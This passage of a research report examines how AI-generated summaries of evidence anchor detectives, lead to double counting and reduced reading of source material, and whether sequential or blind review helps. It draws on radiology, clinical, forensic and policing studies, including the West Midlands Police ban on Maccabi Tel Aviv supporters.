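Experiments give some support to parts of the loop. Barbara O'Brien's volunteers proposed more lines of inquiry aimed at a suspect once they had named one. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a user's wrong hunch made some models miss the evidence against it. Neither experiment began with a machine's summary and followed a person through several rounds of questions. The loop can also break by accident, for example if the detective asks where Daniel was that evening and the answer includes the football message.

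### Counting the same messages twice

The detective can also become too confident without asking any more questions. Suppose five people, including Daniel, are equally likely to have stabbed the victim. The odds that Daniel did it are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. The messages on his phone are four times as likely to exist if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so the detective should multiply the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50 per cent.

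Now suppose the detective reads the summary first and moves to even odds because of it. The detective then opens the flagged messages, sees that they agree with the summary, and multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But the messages were bound to agree with an accurate summary of them, so the detective has counted the same evidence twice and multiplied the odds by 16 instead of four.

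| What the detective counts | Total factor | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the phone | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The messages, once | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The summary and the messages as separate evidence | 16 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Both, plus a colleague's report based on the summary | 64 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Few detectives do sums like these, but they can make the same mistake in words, for example by writing that "the AI analysis and the phone evidence both point to Daniel".

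Checking the summary against the messages still adds something. A careful detective knows that the summary may be wrong and might at first treat it as worth a factor of three instead of four. Finding the messages and confirming that they are genuine raises the factor to four, so the check contributes a factor of four thirds. Rereading the same messages should not raise the total above four unless the original material contains something that the summary left out.

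Double counting can make a suspect seem more guilty or more innocent than the evidence supports. If the messages pointed towards innocence, a detective who counted them twice would rule Daniel out too readily. The mistake favours guilt when the software's selection already does.

### How the theory reaches a prosecutor

The mistake is harder to spot when several people repeat it. The detective tells a colleague that Daniel threatened the victim. The colleague puts this in the interview plan, and a third officer, who has read both the plan and the summary, repeats it in the report for the prosecutor. The prosecutor now has three documents containing the claim. All three are based on one message about sorting somebody out, though they look like separate reasons to believe it. If none of the documents gives its source, the prosecutor can't easily discover that they share one.

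A language model can also invent details that appear to support a detective's theory. Calder and colleagues describe a Hertfordshire Constabulary trial of ADA, a tool that drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman during the interview. A detective who already suspected a woman of average height with brown hair could easily mistake that sentence for a witness's description of her.

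The same paper warns that a model may make several officers' statements about an incident almost identical. Calder and colleagues are concerned that defence lawyers would then accuse the officers of collusion. A prosecutor could make the opposite mistake and take the similar wording as a sign that the officers had independently remembered the same thing.

Such errors can affect a case even if no jury hears them. Defence lawyers advise their clients partly on how strong the prosecution's evidence looks, so an invented detail could influence a decision to plead guilty. In a magistrates' court, the people who rule evidence inadmissible also decide on guilt, and by then they have read it. Calder and colleagues think that police should list a draft containing invented details as unused material, which would give the defence a chance to trace the error. They add that there is no agreement yet on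 how to treat such drafts in general.

### Radiologists who counted twice but trusted too little

Researchers have measured something very like double counting in professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated how likely each patient was to have various abnormalities. The main analysis covered two broad groups of these abnormalities. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI program's estimates, or both. The program had used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists this.

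No medical test could give the right answer in every case, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them, narrowing the average gap by 18 per cent, but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

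To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who combined the two estimates perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's (b) and their own (d). They would also judge the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for overlap, since both estimates came from the same X-ray. The model fitted the radiologists' answers best under the assumption that they ignored this overlap and treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own. They also gave the AI's estimate much too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

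This complicates the idea that people simply trust AI too much. The two mistakes partly cancel out in some situations and add up to a large error in others. The last column shows what the detective in the stabbing case would believe after seeing a summary worth a factor of four, assuming the detective used the same weights as the radiologists.

| Before the detective sees the summary | Correct probability of guilt afterwards | Probability with the radiologists' weights |
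|---|---|---|
| The detective has read the messages (50%) | 50% | 59% |
| The detective has not read them (20%) | 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the summary contains nothing new and the detective becomes too suspicious, though their suspicion stays far below the 80 per cent that full double counting would produce. In the second row, everything in the summary is new and the detective is not suspicious enough. Telling detectives to trust the software less would help in the first situation but make things worse in the second. Telling them which messages a summary is based on would be more useful, because they could see whether they had already taken those messages into account.

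Ignoring the overlap also seems to have made the program harmful in some cases. A radiologist whose only mistake was to give the AI too little weight would still move in the right direction, just not far enough, and so could not do worse with its help. But the radiologists did worse when the program's prediction was uncertain. When the program estimated the chance of an abnormality at between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining their estimates with the program's would have lowered them.

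A vague line in an AI summary might have a similar effect. Suppose the detective already knows that Daniel and the victim had argued, and then reads that Daniel "may have held a grudge". This sounds like another reason to suspect Daniel, but the fact that the software searched 60,000 messages and found nothing stronger could equally count slightly in his favor.

The comparison with detectives has limits. The radiologists had to assess the X-ray, so the experiment did not test whether they would have skipped it if allowed to. The program also produced percentages, which may be easier to discount than a well-written paragraph. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean giving the AI's information more weight than one's own, and they found that radiologists gave it less. But those weights are averages, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the program's help.

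### Experiments on what people learn first

The case for anchoring by an AI summary depends on experiments with other kinds of early information. A direct test would give two groups of detectives the same phone data. One group would first read an AI summary that put Daniel at the top, and the other would start with the messages. The researchers would then compare whom the detectives suspected and what they asked for next. None of the experiments on fingerprint lists, facial recognition scores or advice to Dutch police officers did this, nor did the one with radiologists. The studies of AI summaries and legal memos tested only the software, not the people who read its output.

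Some studies support the idea that an early summary can anchor a theory about a suspect. *Justice at Risk* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on the bias snowball effect, in which a biased reading of one piece of evidence affects the reading of the next. In a series of experiments with students and police officers, an initial belief in a suspect's guilt changed how people judged one item, such as an alibi, and that judgement then changed how they judged another. In other experiments, people who knew of incriminating DNA evidence considered a later eyewitness identification stronger. There is also evidence that people process ambiguous information more quickly and superficially after seeing strong incriminating evidence. A detective who reads a confident AI summary before ambiguous messages would be in much the same position.

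De Beuf and colleagues' own experiments mostly found no such effect. They tested whether an expert's assessment of a defendant's risk of future violence would influence decisions about whether he had committed the crime. In Belgium and the Netherlands, courts can have this information before they decide on guilt. The participants read about a man accused of beating a stranger after an argument outside a bar. He said he had gone straight home, but the victim's girlfriend had hesitantly picked him out of a photo line-up. One group read nothing about his risk, another read that it was low, and a third read that it was high.

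| Participants | Guilty verdicts, no risk information | Guilty verdicts, low risk | Guilty verdicts, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 Belgian students | 73.2% | 70.2% | 79.3% |
| 236 Dutch students | 60.5% | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| 75 Belgians eligible for jury service | 37.0% | 50.0% | 40.9% |

None of the differences in verdicts was statistically significant. In the two later experiments, the risk information also did not significantly affect how incriminating people found the witness statements and the line-up, or how convinced they were of the man's guilt.

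The risk assessment did affect whether the Belgian students believed the defendant. They rated the credibility of his claim of innocence from 1 to 10, and the average was 3.5 without any risk information, 3.3 when his risk was high and 4.2 when it was low. Only the low-risk rating differed significantly from the others. Students who found his claim more credible were also more likely to acquit him, but the researchers measured both after the fact, so this does not show that the risk assessment led to any acquittals. The information that had an effect pointed away from guilt, as it did for the fingerprint examiners who changed their earlier decisions.

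These results give reason to doubt that every official-looking statement about a suspect will sway its readers. They are weaker evidence about early AI summaries, because the participants read the risk assessment last, after all the evidence. De Beuf and colleagues suggest that people may have finished weighing the evidence by then, and that the same paragraph could have more effect if it came first. They did not test this by varying the order.

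The experiments could also have missed a real effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed 298 people in each, and only the first had that many. Even in that one, the odds of a guilty verdict in the high-risk group could plausibly have been anything from slightly lower than in the low-risk group to almost three times as high. The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the people who completed the first experiment for failing questions about what they had read. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment, but busy officers may skim too. A human expert, not an AI, made the risk assessment, and it was a prediction, which readers could set aside more easily than a summary of what the suspect had written on the day of the crime.

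### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In the West Midlands Police case, a false AI result entered a police assessment that already favoured one conclusion. The case concerned planning for a football match, not a criminal suspect, and the software was a general assistant that searched the web. But the force formed a theory about a group of people, gathered support for it and passed it to others who had to make a decision.

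Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force at first planned for away supporters to attend. On 1 October an officer spoke by video to Dutch police about the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. After this conversation and a reading of Dutch official reports, the force changed its mind. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group accepted the police's preferred option and recommended that no away supporters get tickets.

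Public criticism followed, and the chair of the group asked the force to put its reasons in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The force's report contained the fictitious match against West Ham. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the home secretary, set out the police inspectorate's preliminary findings. The chief constable had told inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them clearly that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

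The inspection did find confirmation bias. Cooke concluded that the force's expectations about the supporters had influenced the content of its assessments and how strongly it presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. The force had consulted only Dutch police, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently, and it did not ask local Jewish representatives for their views until it had recommended the ban.

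The false match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the written report. The other seven concerned Amsterdam, and all of them made the disorder or the supporters look worse than the evidence justified. For example, the report put 5,000 Dutch officers on duty, but Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. It also described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, the person in the river was a Maccabi supporter, and pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown him in. By contrast, the sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, does not mention any trouble.

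On this account, the AI error was a small part of the problem. The report also came eight days after the group's first decision, and the police had not mentioned the West Ham match when they briefed the group on 16 October. But Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

Copilot may have had a larger role than the inspection found. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) also found confirmation bias, but cited confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated these claims to the safety advisory group and to the committee. One officer told the inspectors that the force also based its main media messages on the written report. A journalist could then have seen the same claim in the force's press statements, heard it from a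 senior officer, and taken the two as separate confirmation.

The normal checks might have caught some of this. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, said in August 2026 that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog said the 24 October report underpinned the ban, which seems to conflict with Cooke's timeline. Both could be right if the watchdog meant the decision to keep the ban, since the chair had promised to consider the matter afresh.

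If the staff member ran the searches before the force turned against admitting the supporters, the false claims may have helped to create the theory, as the first summary did with Daniel. If the searches came later, the claims supported a view that the officers already held. Cooke's letter gives no date for the search. The watchdog has collected emails, messages and research records from the planning of the match, and its investigation was still open in August.

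## Do people who have a summary read less of the original material?

People who have a summary often read less of the original material, but researchers have mostly measured this in web searches and hospitals, and people who read less were not always less accurate. For the detective with Daniel's phone, reading less could mean opening fewer messages, skimming the ones they open, or opening only the ones the summary cites. A police force would need to measure these separately, because a count of opened messages would not reveal skimming, and a detective who opened every cited message would look thorough without having searched the rest of the phone.

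### Why correct citations don't catch omissions

Citations are attached to sentences in the summary, so a message that the summary leaves out has no citation to click. A detective who opened all 200 messages flagged by tool A in the earlier example would still miss half of the exculpatory messages. The 200 correct links may also make the detective trust the tool more, although they only show that what it included was right.

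Checking for errors is different from checking for omissions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes interviews with four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. One compared each sentence of an answer with the matching part of the contract. Another also clicked through the citations, but then checked whether the answer had missed anything elsewhere in the contract. Checking for omissions means going back to the whole document, which a lawyer can do with most contracts but a detective can't do with 60,000 messages.

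### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

The most detailed measurements of how closely people look come from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI program that marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

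The researchers deliberately included many cases the program had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and had marked something as suspicious in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cancers missed by the AI that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Share of the AI's false alarms that readers correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the cancers missed by the AI | 0.47 | 0.44 |
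| Length of a fixation on the AI's false alarms | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A typical reader therefore found about ten of the 14 cancers without the program, but only five or six when the program had failed to mark them. Eye movements changed much less. The lower rate of fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot, amounts to less than one fewer pause over 25 seconds of reading. Each pause on a false alarm was a fiftieth of a second shorter. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full article from the July 2026 issue of *Radiology*, reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers. The researchers' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, report them for the false alarms.

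Taib, quoted by Hall, attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. Such small differences in search effort seem unlikely to explain the loss of almost half the detections, unless the one pause that readers skipped would often have been on the cancer. Readers may also have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. A detective who dismissed a message because the AI summary left it out would still appear in a police log to have read it.

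The readers may also have become more reluctant to report cancer in the second round. That would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, as happened in these two groups of cases. All ten readers used AI in the second round, so no comparison group read the mammograms twice without it. But the readers' eye movements changed only when the program was wrong, and a general change of habit should have appeared in the other cases too.

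In an earlier experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at most of the image helped because the AI usually directed them to the right place. Taib and colleagues' results show what can happen when it doesn't, but their mix of cases was too unusual to show how often that would happen.

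A mammogram reader has the whole image on the screen, but detectives have to open a message or scroll to it to see what it says, so they may never look at an unflagged message.

### Who opens the sources?

People searching the web rarely open the sources behind an AI summary. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of pages with a summary and 16 per cent of those without.

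People who got a summary may have been asking different kinds of questions. Google produced one for 60 per cent of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", and many of these need only a short answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and still found fewer clicks after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They do not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Even without a summary, 85 per cent of visits to result pages led to no click on a result.

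Asking people to judge an answer does not ensure that they check its sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study in which 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, with no mention of the references in their instructions. The students did the most checking with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. The sample was tiny, and the students faced no consequences if an answer was wrong.

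How a tool displays its sources may affect how many of them people open. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), people examining an AI answer that cited research papers opened a median of two papers with an ordinary interface, and more with one that unfolded the citations step by step. Those using the ordinary interface often questioned a chatbot about the papers instead, and two of them asked it for contradictory evidence.

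Doctors are a better comparison for detectives because they have a professional duty to get the facts right and a long record they could read. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients' histories. For some patients the physicians had only the medical record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 per cent of the questions.

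This did not make the physicians noticeably less accurate. They answered 86.7 per cent of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were not significantly faster overall, although those who used the summary more finished sooner. They also used it selectively, relying on it alone 83 per cent of the time for questions about heart procedures but 28 per cent of the time for questions about reasons to avoid a particular type of drug.

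The researchers had built the summaries around a list of what doctors need to know about heart failure, and the questions covered the same condition. A detective often doesn't know in advance which questions will matter. If nobody has yet asked whether Daniel was in another town, a summary can answer every question on the detective's list and still omit his alibi. The physicians were also less satisfied with how the summaries brought out ambiguous or inconsistent information than with how comprehensive they were, which hints at a weakness here.

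In everyday clinical work the change has been smaller. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied volunteers at a New York health system before and after they got AI summaries of patients' notes. Among the 17 with complete logs, average time spent reviewing a patient's record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and six of them took longer. But the summary appeared in the same part of the software as the notes, so the logged time probably includes reading it, and time spent on the notes may have fallen further. Five of the 22 clinicians in the pilot said they sometimes skipped the full notes.

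Hospitals also have much larger logs. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 requests to Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that is unrelated to the police prototype of the same name. Every claim in Scout's answers has a citation, and clicking on it opens the note or test result behind the claim. The log for each reusable request contains the answer, its citations, the response time and any feedback. To learn whether officers read beyond a summary, a police force would also need to record which original messages they opened, for how long, and whether the summary had cited them.

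### Nobody could read it all

The best argument for AI summaries is that detectives seldom do the thorough reading that summaries might displace. Daniel's 60,000 messages, at ten words each, would take about 42 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Barnhart writes in *Battling Investigator Burnout in the Age of Infinite Digital Evidence* that teams spend more than 20 hours per case reviewing digital evidence, and that many investigators have six to ten cases at once. Barnhart works for Cellebrite, which sells phone-analysis software, but even if the true figure were twice as high, it would not quite be enough time to read Daniel's messages. An average fraud case has 4 million documents, far more than any team could read.

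People also miss things in the material they do read. In *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*, Epstein, the former detective at Magnet Forensics, argues that critics count AI's mistakes but have never measured how completely investigators find relevant evidence. Sunde and Dror's experiment, in which no digital examiner found all 11 traces, suggests that this can be measured, though Epstein thinks doing so is not really feasible. Epstein also proposes testing AI on datasets with known contents, and researchers could give the same datasets to detectives.

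Lawyers have faced this problem for decades because they often have to find the relevant documents in a very large collection. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a keyword search system on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20 per cent. They were experienced and knew the case well, but they could not guess all the words that people had used to describe the same events. Search software is much better now, but a detective who searches Daniel's phone by keyword has the same problem.

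Medical studies suggest that people miss many of the omissions in a summary even with the full text in front of them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read source documents alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. They found 50.4 per cent of the omissions, spending about 11 minutes on each review. They were co-authors of the paper and knew they were looking for omissions, so a busy reader would probably find fewer. In another experiment, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted, and were no better at catching planted factual errors.

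That last result is a reason to doubt that omissions are always harder to notice than false statements, as Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. In that study, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. These counts cover only what the physicians noticed. The tool was also an early version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at once, which would have caused some of the gaps.

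These percentages make it hard to assume that a person who reads everything will find everything. However, none of them measures recall for detectives reading messages. Finding the sentences a summary left out is a different task from finding an alibi in a group chat, and a medical record is usually better organised than the contents of a phone.

### What the summary replaces

A summary's value depends on what the detective would have done without it. The table compares tool A with three alternatives on the same invented phone, which holds 40 incriminating and 20 exculpatory messages. The assumptions are that a keyword search finds 20 per cent of each kind, as in Blair and Maron's test, and that someone who reads everything notices 65 per cent.

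| What the detective does | Incriminating messages found | Exculpatory messages found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the results of a keyword search | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Reads everything | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Reads only what tool A flags, and notices all of it | 36 | 10 | 46 |

Tool A finds more messages in total than any of the three alternatives. But compared with a full reading, it finds ten more incriminating messages and three fewer exculpatory ones. A test of total recall alone would rank the software above the detective, although a suspect with an alibi would have been better off with the detective. Real searches and readers are not even-handed either. A detective who already suspects Daniel may search for threats and skim the football chat, and the tool might then find more exculpatory messages than the detective.

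If the phone would otherwise stay in a queue, even a poor summary can help, since a single exculpatory message may be enough to clear someone. But others may then treat the phone as fully examined. A prosecutor can ask for someone to look at Daniel's phone if they know nobody has, but after receiving a two-page summary they may not realise that nobody has read more than 40 messages. The summary therefore needs to come with a record of what the software searched and what a person read.

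That record matters because the software may not have processed everything either. At Duke, the median cost of a request was $1.51 when it covered a patient's whole history and $0.13 when it covered the last 30 days. To reduce costs, the team replaced the one-click option to search the whole history with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. A police force paying to process millions of messages could also limit the date range, and a detective might not know that a summary of "Daniel's messages" covered only the past month.

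Sometimes an AI summary replaces one written by another person. IT Brew's *When AI is your law-clerk assistant* describes a defence lawyer, Craig Greening, who once hired part-time staff to summarise what he recalled as probably a million pages of evidence from the FBI. Human summaries have gaps too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated GP records, GPT-4 left out important information less often than clinicians did, though the clinicians' summaries scored slightly higher overall. In the Schiedam case, the police wrote their one-sided summary of the bicycle evidence without AI.

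A summary can do the most harm where people would otherwise have read everything, as they might with a short interview or a few days of messages. Transcripts of British asylum interviews are short enough to read in full, and the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises them. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and the Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. The summaries were sometimes inaccurate and gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

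In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must still read all the evidence in each claim. If they do, they must be saving the 23 minutes some other way. They may previously have read the transcript once to understand it and again to write the decision, and the summary may have replaced only the second reading. Or they may now skim transcripts they used to read carefully. To find out, the Home Office would have to measure how long caseworkers spend reading the transcript.

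## Does blind or sequential review reduce the bias?

A rule that caseworkers must read the whole transcript doesn't specify whether they should read it before or after the summary. In sequential review, the reviewer sees information in a fixed order and records a judgement before each new piece. In blind review, the reviewer does not know the theory of the case, the machine's output or a colleague's conclusion. Forensic scientists have recommended both for years, but experiments have had mixed results, and none of those described here tested either method on detectives reading messages.

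### Starting from the evidence

In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a method called linear sequential unmasking for examiners who compare one item with another. A fingerprint examiner, for example, first writes down the features of the crime-scene print and only then looks at the suspect's print. If the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case had done this, their notes would have shown which features they marked in the crime-scene print only after seeing Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later emphasized working in this order more, partly because of the mistake in that case.

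Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 that also covers work without a comparison, such as examining a body or a hard drive. The examiner still starts with the evidence itself and records a judgement. The order of everything else depends on three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
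- Relevance is how much the examiner needs it for the task.

The examiner first gets the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, and never sees anything irrelevant. *Operation makalu air crash* gives examples from identifying bodies by their teeth. A photograph comes before a dental chart because it is more objective, and a record of fillings comes before a history of gum disease because it is more relevant.

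Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet. For each piece of information, someone such as a laboratory's case manager writes down what it is and where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and explains how to limit any harm. The examiner can see information with low ratings early, but should see information with high ratings late or never. The researchers also suggested ratings for common kinds of information, and some of these ratings appear below.

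| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ranks and scores from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These numbers are the researchers' judgements, informed by experiments and meant for laboratories. Detectives would have to change some of them, since a confession is relevant to their work. An AI summary is probably most like the ranks and scores from a fingerprint search, which can bias an examiner but are too useful to discard.

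*Biased and Biasing* also applies the method to police. It recommends that a detective or prosecutor watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony, because footage is more objective, but the passage reports no test of this advice. The criteria can also conflict when applied to messages. The detective should read "I'll sort him out tonight" early because it may be one of the most relevant messages on Daniel's phone, but late because it is also one of the most biasing and most open to interpretation. The worksheet has a separate rating for each criterion, and the user decides how to weigh them.

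### The dispute over showing information later

In its summary *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), CSAFE, the research centre that funded the worksheet, describes the method as effective at any point in an analyst's work. One experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess the risk that a man convicted of raping a colleague would reoffend. Most of them had no experience of such work.

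The participants watched a roughly 90-second video about a standard risk scale, then answered four of the scale's questions about the man's age at release and his criminal record. The researchers told everyone the scale's correct result, which was below-average risk. Before or after using the scale, some participants also read information that it does not use, such as that the man denied the crime or showed no empathy for the victim. Finally, everyone said whether their own assessment would be lower than, equal to or higher than the scale's result.

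| When participants read the irrelevant information | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the scale thought the risk was higher. The irrelevant information had a clear effect, but showing it later made little or no difference. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay did not help as if it did. Without the quarter of participants who had filled in the scale incorrectly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence. Even people who never saw the irrelevant information often raised the risk, perhaps because they already believed that most sexual offenders reoffend, and hiding information cannot remove a belief that the reader already holds.

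Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who had both worked on the worksheet, published a critical commentary in 2025. Oberlader and Verschuere's reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), summarises the commentary's three main objections. The first is that the expanded method excludes irrelevant information altogether, so an experiment that only delayed it was not a fair test. The second is that real experts do not learn the correct score before making their assessment. The third is that the experiment could not show how anyone's judgement changed as they read more.

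Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists often cannot avoid irrelevant information, because they must analyse the whole file and have little guidance on what matters in it. They had given all participants the correct score so that everyone started from the same point, but accepted that this made the task less realistic. They also accepted that they had not measured how people changed their minds, and called for studies of experts that test the whole method, including the requirement to document changes.

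The first objection matters less for the police than for a laboratory. A detective cannot leave the confession out of a case, just as the psychologist cannot leave out half the file, so delaying when they see it is often the only option. Another weakness of the experiment is that participants filled in a scale before they read the irrelevant information, but did not record their own view of the risk. Someone who has written "below average, because of his age and record" may need a better reason to change that view than someone who has only ticked four boxes.

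Two more experiments found that contextual information influenced people's final judgements. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. They received contextual information before scoring, after scoring or not at all. The information did not affect their scores, but it strongly biased their overall judgements, even when they received it after scoring. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases with a single gunshot wound. They changed the conclusions they had drawn from the autopsy to fit the other information, regardless of the order in which they received it.

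The second of these results need not be a mistake, because a wound often reveals little about who fired the gun. The paper suggests that order matters least when the physical evidence contributes very little or settles the question. Many messages are somewhere in between. But these experiments give a detective little reason to expect that reading the messages first will protect a final judgement made after reading everything. The detective does gain a record of the earlier judgement, which a supervisor can compare with the final one.

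Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it. Blind review avoids this problem by withholding the information, but it can only help if that information would have biased the reader. Pena and colleagues found no benefit from blind review among fingerprint examiners, perhaps because the hidden information would not have biased them, or because the effect was too small to detect. They called for more research on how to redact case files.

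Blind review is also meant to make a second opinion independent. In the Mayfield case, the examiners who checked the match knew that a colleague had already declared it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues argue that people in this position tend to agree, so their agreement adds little. Seeing someone else's conclusion also influenced Langenburg's fingerprint specialists, but it made them more reluctant to declare a match.

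### Should people see the AI's answer first or second?

Researchers have tested the order of review more directly with medical AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The AI is old now, but the experiment is still useful because the participants were professionals doing a familiar task.

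| Result | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which people found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings that experts rarely disagree about. The differences are small and the groups were tiny, but the results are consistent with anchoring, since people who saw the AI's answer at once followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the AI first made almost no difference for findings that could be life-threatening, so the radiologists may have looked more carefully when more was at stake.

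The software's flags themselves affected what radiologists reported. A red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60 per cent. Of the radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, 20 per cent reported a finding when the confidence was just below this threshold and 48 per cent when it was at or just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. A police tool that flags messages above some score could similarly make two messages with nearly equal scores look very different to a detective.

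Answering first took no longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per X-ray. But the radiologists who answered first made very little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. These 70 were about 5 per cent of the answers that differed from the AI's.

That was probably too few. These radiologists' final answers still differed from the AI's on about 11 per cent of findings. The AI was right on 94 per cent of all findings, and the radiologists were right on 90 per cent. Every answer was yes or no, so one side was right in each disagreement, and it must have been the AI about two times in three. An answer counted as right if it matched at least half of the experts who had labelled the X-rays earlier, so this is not certain, but the radiologists apparently rejected many correct answers from the AI.

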